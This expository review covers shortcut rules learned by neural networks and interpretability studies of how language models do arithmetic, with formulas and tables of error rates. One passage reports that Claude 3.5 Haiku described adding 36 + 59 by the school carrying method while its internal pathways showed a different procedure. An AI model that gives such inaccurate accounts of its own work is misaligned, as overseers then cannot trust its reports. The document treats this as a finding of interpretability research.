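A narrow rule can do well on random problems. Suppose, for example, that a model learns to add by training on random sums. Each digit of the answer depends on whether a carry arrives from the next column to the right. If the digits in that column add up to 10 or more, it produces a carry, and if they add up to 8 or less, it does not. If they add up to 9, it produces a carry only when it receives one, which depends on the column to its right.

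The general rule keeps checking columns to the right until it finds one that does not add up to 9. The model checks only two columns and carries nothing if both add up to 9, so it gets a digit wrong when a carry enters those columns from the right.

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9 and 45 add up to 10 or more. If $c$ is the chance that a column far from the right-hand end receives a carry, then $c=0.45+0.1c$, which gives $c=0.5$. The chance of an error at a given digit is

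$$0.1\times0.1\times0.5=0.005.$$

The three lowest digits of the answer are always right, because the model checks every column that could affect them. A sum of two $n$-digit numbers has $n+1$ answer digits, counting a possible extra one at the front, so $n-2$ of them are at risk. If the errors were independent, the share of sums with at least one wrong digit would be

$$1-0.995^{\,n-2},$$

which is 3.0% for eight-digit numbers and 39% for 100-digit numbers. In fact wrong digits tend to come together, since a carry that should pass through three 9s makes two digits wrong. An exact count gives 2.7% and 36%.

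The model's answer to 99999 + 1 is 99000. The units column adds up to 10, and the model correctly passes the carry to the next two columns. From the thousands column onwards, the two columns immediately to the right each add up to 9 before any carry, so the model drops the carry. It makes this mistake on every sum of this kind with three or more 9s.

On two-digit sums this rule is always right. On random three-digit sums it is wrong about once in 222, so a test of 1,000 would contain four or five errors, which an examiner could easily mistake for slips. Training on longer sums would favor checking more columns, but each extra column checked removes nine tenths of the remaining errors, so the gain from adding another keeps shrinking. A rule that checks a fixed number of columns will still fail on sums like 99999 + 1 if they are long enough.

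Some real models seem to check only one column. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, studied Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two small language models that write numbers one digit at a time from left to right. To write the 4 in 147 + 255 = 402, a model has to account for a carry from the units, which passes through the tens because they add up to 9. The researchers tested the models on five sets of 100 sums, each with a different pattern of carrying. The models did well on the three sets where the tens column alone determines the first digit, and struggled on the two where the tens add up to 9.

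Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model that checks one column and guesses when its digits add up to 9 would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. The two models scored between 94.6% and 98.0%. But the calculation treats all 19 possible column totals as equally likely, when 9 is the most common. With random digits the rule would score about 95%, so Gemma, at 97% to 98%, did better than the rule predicts. The five sets are stronger evidence than the overall score because they show where the errors fall. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports a similar pattern in models given 20-digit sums, which failed almost only when there were at least three carries, two of them in a row.

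### Rules that tie in training

Sometimes training does not strongly favor either rule. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, then determine which model it produces.

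One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the rate of transmission $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early on, the number of infections grows at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so the early data determine only this difference. Infections grow at 0.3 per day both for a disease with $\beta=1.3$ and $D=1$ and for one with $\beta=0.35$ and $D=20$. But by the model's equations, the share of the population infected at once peaks at 3% for the first disease and 58% for the second. A program that fits the early data can return either pair of values, depending on where its search begins.

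D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real genetic data. They built 1,000 models to predict pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection from groups of closely related genetic variants. The models performed about equally well on people from the mainly British training population, but their performance varied much more on people from other backgrounds. A model's rank in the British group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other group (0.135).

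Underspecification, where several rules fit the training data equally well, differs from cases where the unreliable rule fits best. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around moles they suspect are cancerous, and one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink. The marks reflect the doctor's judgement, which may add information that the image of the mole lacks, so the model that is most accurate on the training data has to use them. Every training run would then learn the same fault, whereas under underspecification the runs should differ.

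Training several copies of a network with different seeds is a useful test for shortcuts, but it can miss one. If a shortcut fits the training data as well as the correct rule and is easier for every network to learn, all the copies will give the same wrong answers where the two rules differ.

### Two ways to sort a list

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration of a tie. They trained small transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers, picked at random from a range such as 1 to 256. The model writes the numbers from smallest to largest, so at each step it must find the next larger number in the list. The transformers had two layers of attention, although one is enough for the task.

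Gatmiry and colleagues studied trained models that sorted lists of 16 perfectly. When they switched off the second attention layer in each model, some models stayed as accurate as before, while the accuracy of others fell to almost zero. Almost none fell in between. They call the first kind single-stage and the second two-stage. On lists longer than 16, the two-stage models remained almost perfect and the single-stage models failed.

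The single-stage models have trouble with numbers that are close together. The average gap between neighbours in a sorted list of $K$ numbers from 1 to $N$ is

$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}.$$

With numbers up to 256, the average gap between neighboring numbers in the sorted list is about 15 for a list of 16, 2 for a list of 128, and 1 for a list of 256, which must contain every number. A random list of 16 has on average about one pair of consecutive numbers, so small gaps do occur in training, but lists with many small gaps almost never occur. Single-stage models fail on lists of consecutive numbers, even short ones, but such lists are too rare in training to affect their scores.

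Results from training on lists of different lengths support this explanation. Single-stage models trained on lists of 32 numbers got 89% of positions right when all 32 numbers were consecutive, and two-stage models got them all right. The chance of such a list appearing in training is about $10^{-39}$. After training on lists of 64, where small gaps are common, single-stage models also handled consecutive numbers perfectly. But longer lists contain fewer large gaps, and the largest gap the models could handle shrank. So both kinds of model failed on gaps that were rare in their training.

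In most two-stage models, the first layer handles small gaps and the second handles larger ones. Gatmiry and colleagues also think the first layer gives the second an upper limit for the next number, which narrows the search. To test this, they forced the first layer to attend to a number they chose. The second layer's attention usually moved to a number between the current one and the chosen one. This worked less well when the chosen number was very close to the current one, so the upper limit probably matters most at intermediate gaps.

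A small change to the initial weights determined which solution a model learned. Of 100 training runs in which both layers started at a scale of 0.01, 26 produced two-stage models. Every run did when the second layer's scale was raised to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012 instead. This is probably because larger initial weights let a layer learn sooner, so a first layer with larger weights solves the task before the second becomes useful. Task difficulty also mattered. Two-stage models were more common when the numbers came from a wider range, and less common when the network had more room to represent each number.

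### Does the simpler solution generalise better?

If "simpler" means using fewer layers, sorting is a counterexample to many researchers' expectation that simpler solutions generalise better. But the result reversed when Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of network to find the smallest number in a list. Some models again used one attention layer and others used two, but those that used one did better on longer lists.

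Two-stage models failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. Single-stage models handled those lists better but had more trouble with repeated numbers. A third task involved repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fits into the remaining sum. Models that relied more on the second layer tended to generalise better on this task, though the link was weaker than in sorting.

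These results suggest that asking which problems each solution gets wrong, and whether those problems will be more common in use, is more useful than asking which solution is simpler. Longer lists are crowded, for example, and single-stage models fail on crowded lists when sorting, whereas two-stage models fail on them when finding the minimum.

Even in sorting, the number of layers only partly explains the failure. One-layer models sorted longer lists correctly when the researchers gave each layer two attention heads, which are separate attention calculations that run side by side. So one layer can be enough, and the failure comes from relying on a single head for the whole task.

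Using fewer layers is also only one meaning of "simple". A one-layer solution could still take more bits to describe than a deeper one, so the experiment does not contradict the error bound for shortest rules, which requires a measure of length fixed in advance. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) objects more broadly that recent explanations of neural networks appeal to the simplicity of the individual model without a proof comparable to that of classical theory, which links generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models.

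### Training problems that are too hard

The training data can also lead a model to learn a shortcut, even when every answer in the data is correct. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies the task of deciding, for every pair of points in a graph (a network of points joined by lines), whether a path connects them.

Two-layer transformers trained on random graphs with 20 points were almost perfect on new random graphs. But they almost never got everything right on a graph made of two separate chains of ten points, or of two separate groups in which every point is joined to every other. Adding more layers did not fix this.

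A general method for checking whether a path connects two points starts from a table $A$ with a 1 for each pair of directly joined points and for each point paired with itself. The entries of $A^k$ count the routes of $k$ steps between points, where a step may stay in place, so an entry above zero means there is a path of at most $k$ steps. In the simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analyse, each layer can multiply three copies of its input, so the reach triples with every layer, from 1 step to 3, then 9. They prove that a model with $L$ layers can be right on every graph whose longest shortest path has at most $3^L$ steps, and that with non-negative weights it must fail on some graph where that path has $3^L + 1$ steps.

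In two chains of ten points, the longest path is only nine steps, so a two-layer model could solve them. The trained models failed because they had partly learned another rule, based on how many neighbours each point has. In a random graph, two points with many neighbours are usually connected. In the graph with two separate groups, every point has nine neighbours, so this rule wrongly treats the groups as connected.

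Ye and colleagues show, under some assumptions about the symmetry of the weights, how training determines which rule a model learns. Early in training, both rules grow stronger because both get easy pairs right. After that, graphs with separate parts weaken neighbour-counting, because it predicts connections that do not exist. But if two connected points are further apart than the model can reach, the general method gets them wrong and neighbour-counting may get them right. Each such example strengthens neighbour-counting, which fades away if there are few of them and stays if there are many.

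The remedy is to remove the training graphs that are too hard for the model. Standard two-layer transformers trained on the remaining graphs did generalise to the separate chains. The simplified models also tolerated a small share of these harder graphs. But removing too many graphs was harmful. One-layer models did best when their training included paths of up to three steps, their limit, and did not learn to handle longer chains when the researchers left those paths out.

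This somewhat resembles VanLehn's suspicion that pupils acquire lasting bugs when a test requires steps they have not learned. The mechanism differs because the model receives the right answers. It cannot reach them by the general method, so training reinforces another way of reaching them.

### Training problems that are too alike

Lack of variety can have the same effect. An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it, so the model can continue "A B … A" with "B". Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) asked in *From Shortcut to Induction Head* when training produces an induction head and when it produces a rule based on position.

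In one copying task, a special trigger token appears twice, and the model has to copy the token that followed its first appearance. In each training sequence, $\ell$ irrelevant tokens come before the first trigger, and another $\ell$ come between the answer and the second trigger. This puts the answer at position $\ell+2$ and the second trigger at position $2\ell+3$. The model can therefore work out the answer's position from the second trigger's position, without finding the first trigger. If the second trigger is at position 9, for example, the model can copy position 5. This rule works on every training sequence, but it fails on a test sequence with one irrelevant token before the first trigger and five after the answer. The second trigger is still at position 9, so the model would copy position 5, but the right answer is at position 3.

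Varying $\ell$ weakens the positional rule. Each value of $\ell$ teaches the model a different link between positions, while every sequence strengthens the same habit of finding the trigger. Kawata and colleagues measure the balance with

$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\,(q_\ell/\ell)}{\sum_\ell\,(q_\ell/\ell)},$$

where $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with that value. If $\ell$ is always 3, then $R=1$. If it is equally likely to be any whole number from 3 to 8, $R$ falls to about 0.27.

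The model provably learns to copy correctly for all spacings when $R$ is below one threshold, and provably fails on some spacings when $R$ is above another. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of different trigger tokens. More triggers make the general rule harder to learn because each sequence strengthens the link for only one of them.

Adding short sequences is also an inefficient way to add variety, because the formula divides $q_\ell$ by $\ell$, so a short spacing produces a stronger positional link than an equally common long one. The most efficient training mix that meets the condition $R\leq 1/4$ uses spacings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, which makes all four links equally strong.

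The proofs cover a one-layer model whose input includes the previous token's identity and whose two sets of weights are each trained with a single large step. In a three-layer transformer with ordinary training, Kawata and colleagues found the same shift from position to content as variety increased, but it was more gradual.

Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a transformer on short descriptions of coloured shapes in which each shape had a label. When asked for the label of the red shape, the model had to find which shape was red and then which label belonged to it. It was perfect with up to eight shapes but only 37.2% accurate with more, and tests of its internal workings showed that it relied almost entirely on position.

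The researchers then continued the training with pictures of the shapes and later mixed in text again, never using more than eight shapes. Accuracy on longer text descriptions rose to 69.5%, and the model now matched shapes mainly by content. A picture has no fixed reading order, so the positional rule no longer worked. Pictures also take up more tokens, which exposes the model to a wider range of positions. When the researchers widened the range without pictures, by inserting blank tokens into the text, accuracy rose to 57.5%, so the wider range probably explains only part of the gain.

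### What recursion keeps out of view

A developer can hide the information that a shortcut uses instead of changing the examples. A reasoning model usually writes all its working into one growing text and can draw on any of it. A recursive language model opens a separate text for each subproblem, solves it there and passes only the answer back.

For example, to find the last digit of $(2\times2)^2+1$, a recursive model opens a text for the square and, within it, another for the doubling. The doubling text returns 4, the squaring text returns 6 (the last digit of 16), and the outer text gives 7. While the model is squaring 4, it cannot use the rest of the working.

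A recursive transformer has little advantage on familiar problems over one that reads the whole text. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer that reads the whole text can imitate a recursive one with only a modest increase in size. The model could learn this imitation, but a shorter rule that uses other parts of the text may fit the training data just as well.

They prove that this causes errors. Suppose a model that reads the whole text has learned a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than any fitting rule that uses only the current subproblem. Then the model answers at least one subproblem from training correctly in its original context but wrongly on its own. If there were no such subproblem, the same rule would also work from the subproblem alone, so it could not be shorter than every rule that does.

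In the experiments, ordinary and recursive six-layer transformers evaluated expressions whose answers were single digits. They were trained only on problems with working of up to 595 tokens. On new problems with working between half that limit and the full limit, both models scored 99.6%. When the working was 25% to 50% longer than the limit, the ordinary model fell to 24.5% while the recursive one stayed at 99.3%. Beyond five times the limit, the recursive model also fell, to 76.4%, because some individual subproblems were now longer than any in training.

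Yang and colleagues tested whether shortcuts could cause such failures by planting cues that matched the answer in training but not in the test. In one case, a number from deep inside the working always equalled the final answer during training. On the test, the ordinary model gave that number 92.7% of the time and was right 7% of the time. Across six such cues, its answers followed the cue on 70% to 99% of test problems. The recursive models answered 86% to 99.7% of the problems correctly.

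The researchers placed every cue where only the ordinary model could read it, so the comparison favours recursion by design. Hiding what surrounds a subproblem cannot remove a shortcut within it. For example, the rule that accepts only 01 and 0011 uses the same digits as the correct rule, and the carry rule that checks two columns uses fewer digits than the correct carry rule.

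## How language models do arithmetic internally

Different procedures can give the same answers, so researchers sometimes look at the calculations inside a model to find out which one it has learned. In small language models doing short sums, they have found neither a stored table of all the answers nor the column method that schools teach.

### Finding the parts that matter

In each transformer layer, a block of neurons follows the attention step and processes each token separately. Each neuron has an activation, a number that measures how strongly it responds to the input, and it contributes to the layer's output in proportion to that number.

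In ablation, researchers switch off a neuron, or replace its activation with an average, and check whether the model's answers get worse. This shows whether the answers depend on the neuron, but not what the neuron does.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) ran a model on "226 − 68 =" and separately on a problem with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =". They then copied the activations of one part of the model from the second run into the first, a method called activation patching. If 38 becomes more likely and 158 less likely, that part helps determine the answer.

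An attribution graph maps how the active parts of a model influence one another on a single prompt. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a second network to imitate the neurons using features, units that people can interpret more easily. When this network replaced the neurons, the model gave the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. For each graph, they therefore add a correction that makes the outputs match. They then test the graph's predictions by changing features in the original model. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people have also had to label the features by ad hoc judgement.

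Most of the models in these experiments are open ones with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, such as GPT-J, Pythia and Meta's Llama 3. The only other general-purpose model is Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. All are much weaker than today's leading models, and they had to answer immediately, usually in a single token. A reasoning model can avoid much of this internal computation by writing out a long sum in easy steps, and a model with a code tool can avoid it by running a program.

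### Neurons that respond to narrow patterns

Nikankin and colleagues studied four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B, which represents every whole number up to 999 as one token. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, where neurons in the second half of the model's layers build up the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers are enough to achieve most of the model's performance on a given operation.

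The researchers plotted how strongly each important neuron responded to different pairs of numbers. Some responded when the first number was even, and others when the result was between 150 and 180, left a particular remainder when divided, or contained certain digits. They matched 91% of the neurons to at least one such pattern and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

For 226 − 68, a neuron for results between 150 and 180 raises the score of the correct answer, 158, along with the scores of other numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers below 165. The first two together favour 158, 168 and 178, and the third puts 158 ahead of the other two, so the three neurons together identify an answer that none of them identifies alone.

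Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems with that pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from a starting point of 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems. The model could still solve many problems with the pattern because neurons for other patterns also supported the right answer. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched a particular problem brought accuracy close to zero. The researchers could choose these neurons based on the numbers in the problem, which is strong evidence that the patterns matter.

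Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, which suggests that a shortage of matching neurons did not cause the errors. However, these neurons together gave slightly less support to the correct answer than they did on the problems the model got right. A neuron that matches even first numbers, for example, may fail to respond to 226. Weak support for the right answer is close to what it means for a model to be wrong, so this finding explains little about why a particular problem fails or which wrong number the model gives.

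### Numbers as points on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined how models represent numbers. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

Researchers have found that a language model's activations for a number place it on a line and on several circles at once. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so positions repeat after that many numbers. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* gives the example of 17, whose positions on the four circles are 1, 2, 7 and 17, the remainders when 17 is divided by each period.

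On a circle with period $T$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $2\pi a/T$. To add two numbers, a model can add their angles:

$$\frac{2\pi a}{T}+\frac{2\pi b}{T}=\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T}.$$

In the sum 36 + 59, the two numbers are at 216° and 324° on the circle with period 10, where each unit is 36°. These angles add up to 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6°, so the numbers are at 129.6° and 212.4°. These add up to 342°, the position of 95.

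A small error in the angle could turn 95 into 94 or 96 on the largest circle, but those numbers are much further from 95 on the smaller ones. Goodfire, an interpretability company, suggests that models keep the smaller circles for this reason, but says the question is partly open.

To test whether GPT-J uses this representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the real activations for a number with those that the line and circles predict. This restored most of the effect of the real activations on the answer. They could not determine exactly how the neurons combine the two angles, and they say this may be only one of several methods the models use. The representation also explained division, multiplication and simple equations less well.

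The circles and the heuristics may be two descriptions of the same calculation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identifies 28 neurons in a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B that compute sums, and groups them by the circle to which they contribute. A neuron that contributes to the circle with period 2 separates odd sums from even ones, so it also fits Nikankin and colleagues' description of a heuristic. But Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size to change the model's answers by moving points on them, so other signals probably affect the answer too.

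### The pathways for 36 + 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The attribution graph contains two main pathways that run in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its exact last digit.

In the rough pathway, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. In the exact pathway, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5, like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

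Neither pathway carries a one from the units to the tens. The rough pathway supplies the tens digit, and its estimate only has to be within 5 of 95, because the nearest other numbers ending in 5 are 85 and 105.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, its explanation was that it had added the units, carried the one and added the tens. The graph for its answer again showed the two pathways instead. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human-written text but had to develop its own way of doing it. The graph captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the model may carry even though the graph shows no carrying step. Still, the mismatch is a good reason not to diagnose a model's procedure from its own description.

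The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active in text with no plus sign. In a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers count from 1959, it helps the model predict the year 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced it with the feature for numbers that end in 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

### The same neurons in different questions

Llama 3.1 8B also uses its addition neurons for months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by copying activations from questions about months into ordinary sums, which often made the model output the total.

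The model gives the wrong answer when asked which month is 20 months after October. To reach the correct answer, June, it has to add 20 and 10 and then convert 30 to the sixth month. In the same test, when the model had answered a months question wrongly, the copied activations still produced the correct total 63% of the time, so in those cases the addition had worked and the conversion to a month had failed.

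Sometimes the copied activations produced 114 instead of 14. This may be because every circle's period divides 100, so 14 and 114 fall at the same point on each circle. The model needs another signal to tell them apart, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that it may not represent the hundreds in questions about months, where the totals are always small.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether a model uses the same neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on multiplication was 75% in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in word problems, yet many of its most important neurons were the same in all three forms.

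When the model had solved a problem in one form but failed it in another, Naganna and colleagues copied the activations of these shared neurons from the first form to the second. This corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come mostly from how the shared neurons activate, not from separate circuits for each form.

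The copied activations may have already contained the right answer, since they came from layers where the model is already producing it. The original mistake could have happened earlier, for instance in finding the numbers in a word problem. The shared neurons also did not always respond to the same patterns. Only 54% of the shared addition neurons fell into exactly the same categories in all three forms, and the average over the four operations was 31%.

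A model can compute the right answer and then replace it with a memorised wrong one. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on four-digit sums, 5% of which were labelled with wrong answers. The model first learned to add, correctly answering even the mislabelled sums, and only later memorised the wrong labels. Even when it output the memorised first digit, the researchers could still read the correct one from the middle of the network on about half of those sums. A wrong answer can therefore be an isolated exception in a model that otherwise adds correctly.

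### Learning the highest digit first

Pupils learn to add from the units column upwards, because each column may pass a carry to the next. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, with about 10 million parameters, on sums of four numbers, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. The models learned to predict the digits in the opposite order, from the thousands to the units, even when they had to write the answer starting with the units.

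Zhao and colleagues attribute this to how well a single input digit predicts the answer's digits. If one of the four numbers has a large hundreds digit, the sum is more likely to have a large thousands digit. But knowing one number's units digit doesn't help predict the sum's units digit, because the other three numbers are random and make every digit from 0 to 9 equally likely. The model would need all four units digits to predict it.

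A lower digit becomes easier to predict once the model has information about carries. For example, if a column in a sum of two numbers contains a 7 and produces no carry, its answer digit must be 7, 8 or 9. Learning the higher digits gives the model some of this information, which helps it learn the lower ones.

To test the explanation, the researchers replaced the thousands digit of each answer with a random digit. The models then failed to learn the other digits, even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. They also failed when the answers were correct but the training loss excluded the thousands digit, so the random labels were not the only cause of the failure.

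The order in which models learn the digits of an answer differs for other operations. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to multiply a long number by a single digit, the models learned the answer's digits from both ends inward. The units digit is easy to learn here because it depends on only two input digits.

### What fails when the numbers get longer

A model may fail to add longer numbers even if it has seen every step needed to add a single column. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained tiny transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These sums contain all 200 combinations of two digits with or without an incoming carry, so a model that applied the steps column by column could add numbers of any length.

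The models got 92% of the sums right in their original layout, such as 49 + 07 = 056, but only 0.08% when Shintani put an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049 + 007 = 0056. Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the sums with extra zeros to 44%, but lowered accuracy on the original layout to 59%.

Another problem then appeared with true three-digit sums. The largest sum in training was 99 + 99 = 198, so the hundreds digit of the answer was always 0 or 1 and showed only whether the tens had produced a carry. The models continued to treat it as a carry digit on the larger sums. On 241 + 320 = 561, this shortcut would give a hundreds digit of 0 instead of 5. Training on examples aimed at this error reversed the models' preference for the carry digit, but training on the same amount of ordinary extra data did not.

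The models now often got the higher digits right but the tens and units wrong. Further examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct higher ones raised accuracy to 54–70%, depending on how the sums carried. With an equal amount of ordinary data instead, accuracy was 31–42%.

When a slightly larger model got the higher digits right, almost all its remaining errors were in the tens digit alone. That digit tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. Training aimed at this error raised accuracy from 66% to 82% on sums with a carry into the thousands.

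Shintani calls these four problems stages. Successive repairs exposed them in this order, but a model does not necessarily go through them in turn when it answers a question. The models had only one or two layers, so larger ones may fail differently. But the experiment shows that a model can see every step it needs and still not learn to apply those steps in a new position.

### Heuristics or an algorithm?

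Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do not use a single coherent algorithm for arithmetic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark call the addition of angles an algorithm. For two-digit sums, they may disagree mostly about terminology. A table of last digits combined with an estimate that is always within 5 of the true sum would give the right answer every time, as column addition does, no matter how many separate neurons were involved.

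The difference matters more for longer numbers. Column addition repeats the same step, so the same rules work for numbers of any length. The table of last digits also works at any length, but the rough estimate has to become more precise. It has to narrow the answer to one of 20 groups of ten when adding two-digit numbers, one of 200 when adding three-digit numbers, and one of ten times as many for each further digit. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a sum near 1,650. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that all three of their models did worse on larger numbers, even below 100. This fits the account above, but another possible reason is that models may see larger numbers less often in training.

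The possible procedures also predict different wrong answers:

| What goes wrong | Answer to 36 + 59 | Errors on other two-digit sums |
|---|---|---|
| Column addition leaves out the carry | 85 | Ten too low whenever the units add up to 10 or more |
| The rough estimate is too far off | 85 or 105 | Too high or too low by a multiple of ten, with or without a carry |
| The last-digit pathway fails | A number near 95, such as 94 or 96 | About the right size, with the wrong last digit |
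| Many heuristics together give the right answer too little support | No particular number | Dependent on the exact pair of numbers |

A model that answers 85 when the correct sum is 95 may have missed a carry or made a poor estimate. Testing it on a sum that needs no carry, such as 31 + 54 = 85, can help distinguish the two causes. If it answers 75 or 95 to that sum, a missing carry can't explain the error.

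Errors from weakly supported answers would be harder to classify. On a test of different sums they would look like slips, but if the same pair of numbers always activated the neurons in the same way, the model would favour the same wrong answer each time that pair appeared. The apparently random carrying errors that *AI-rithmetic* found in frontier models may have the same cause, but experiments on small models with single-token answers cannot show whether they do.

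## Failures that grow with the length of the problem

A model may have a suitable procedure and still fail when a problem needs many steps. Each step adds another chance of an independent error, and a single error spoils the answer. If the problem is longer than any in training, digits or steps can fall at unfamiliar positions. The intermediate result that the model carries from step to step can also drift until the next step no longer works on it.

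### Slips that add up

Suppose a procedure has $n$ steps, and each goes wrong with probability $p$ whatever happens at the others. One step is right with probability $1-p$, two steps are both right with probability $(1-p)(1-p)$, and all $n$ are right with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step ($p = 0.01$), it solves 90% of ten-step problems, 37% of 100-step problems and 0.7% of 500-step problems, although it follows the same procedure throughout. To solve 90% of the 500-step problems, it would have to cut its error rate to about one step in 4,700. These figures assume that a mistake is equally likely at every step and that the model never corrects one.

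### How models get long sums wrong

For *AI-rithmetic*, researchers at Google gave six models 100 random sums at every length from one to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Two kinds of error account for most of the wrong answers:

| Model | Share of errors that are misalignments or close carries |
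|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% |

In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. The sum 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the second number one place to the left gives 1790115. The researchers count an answer as misaligned if its first six digits match a shifted sum, a match that would rarely happen by chance. Most of the errors Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 make are misalignments.

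A close carry is a column that adds up to 9 or 10, including any carry it receives. A model may carry from a 9 or fail to carry from a 10, which makes the next digit to the left off by one. For example, it might answer 11 + 19 with 20 instead of 30. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors occur in close carries.

The misalignments are partly predictable, so they are not independent errors. GPT-5 splits long numbers into three-digit tokens, with any leftover digits in a shorter token at the end, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which also seem to use three-digit tokens, most often shifted a number by three places. Gemini and Gemma, which seem to use one-digit tokens, most often shifted it by one. But the models with one-digit tokens made more misalignments overall, so long tokens cannot be the only cause.

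Errors on close carries fit the formula better. The researchers used sums with exactly 15 close carries, set $p$ to match each model's error rate, and looked at where the first error fell. If errors are independent, the probability that a model gets exactly $i$ close carries right before its first error is $p(1-p)^i$. Gemma 3 27B followed this pattern closely. Several other models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, near the units. Because every sum had 15 close carries, the test does not show whether $p$ stays the same as sums get longer.

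### Errors that build up together

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, varied the length of the problem and found that $(1-p)^n$, the accuracy expected if each of $n$ steps fails independently with probability $p$, fits the results badly. They suggest that the model, which should attend to only a few relevant tokens at each step, also attends slightly to irrelevant ones. The same parameters process every token, so a slight fault in them affects the whole task and the errors are correlated.

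They describe the largest disturbance during a task by $q$ numbers, each normally distributed with a spread proportional to the task's length $c$. The model writes a wrong token when the combined size of these numbers passes a threshold. This gives an accuracy of

$$a=\frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\;\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\,\frac{q}{2rc^2}\right),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, $\gamma$ is its incomplete version, and $r$ measures the noise per token. They interpret $q$ as roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When $q=2$, the formula reduces to $1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. The table compares this case, with $r=0.0001$, to independent slips that give the same accuracy at length 100.

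| Length | Correlated noise | Independent slips |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

With correlated noise, accuracy stays almost perfect for a while and then falls steeply, so tests on short problems give little warning.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including reversing lists and multiplying, with three reasoning models and about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted well in almost every case but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the errors were erratic. When they told the model to follow a fixed digit-by-digit method, the formula fitted again. They suspect that without this instruction the model uses different methods for different lengths.

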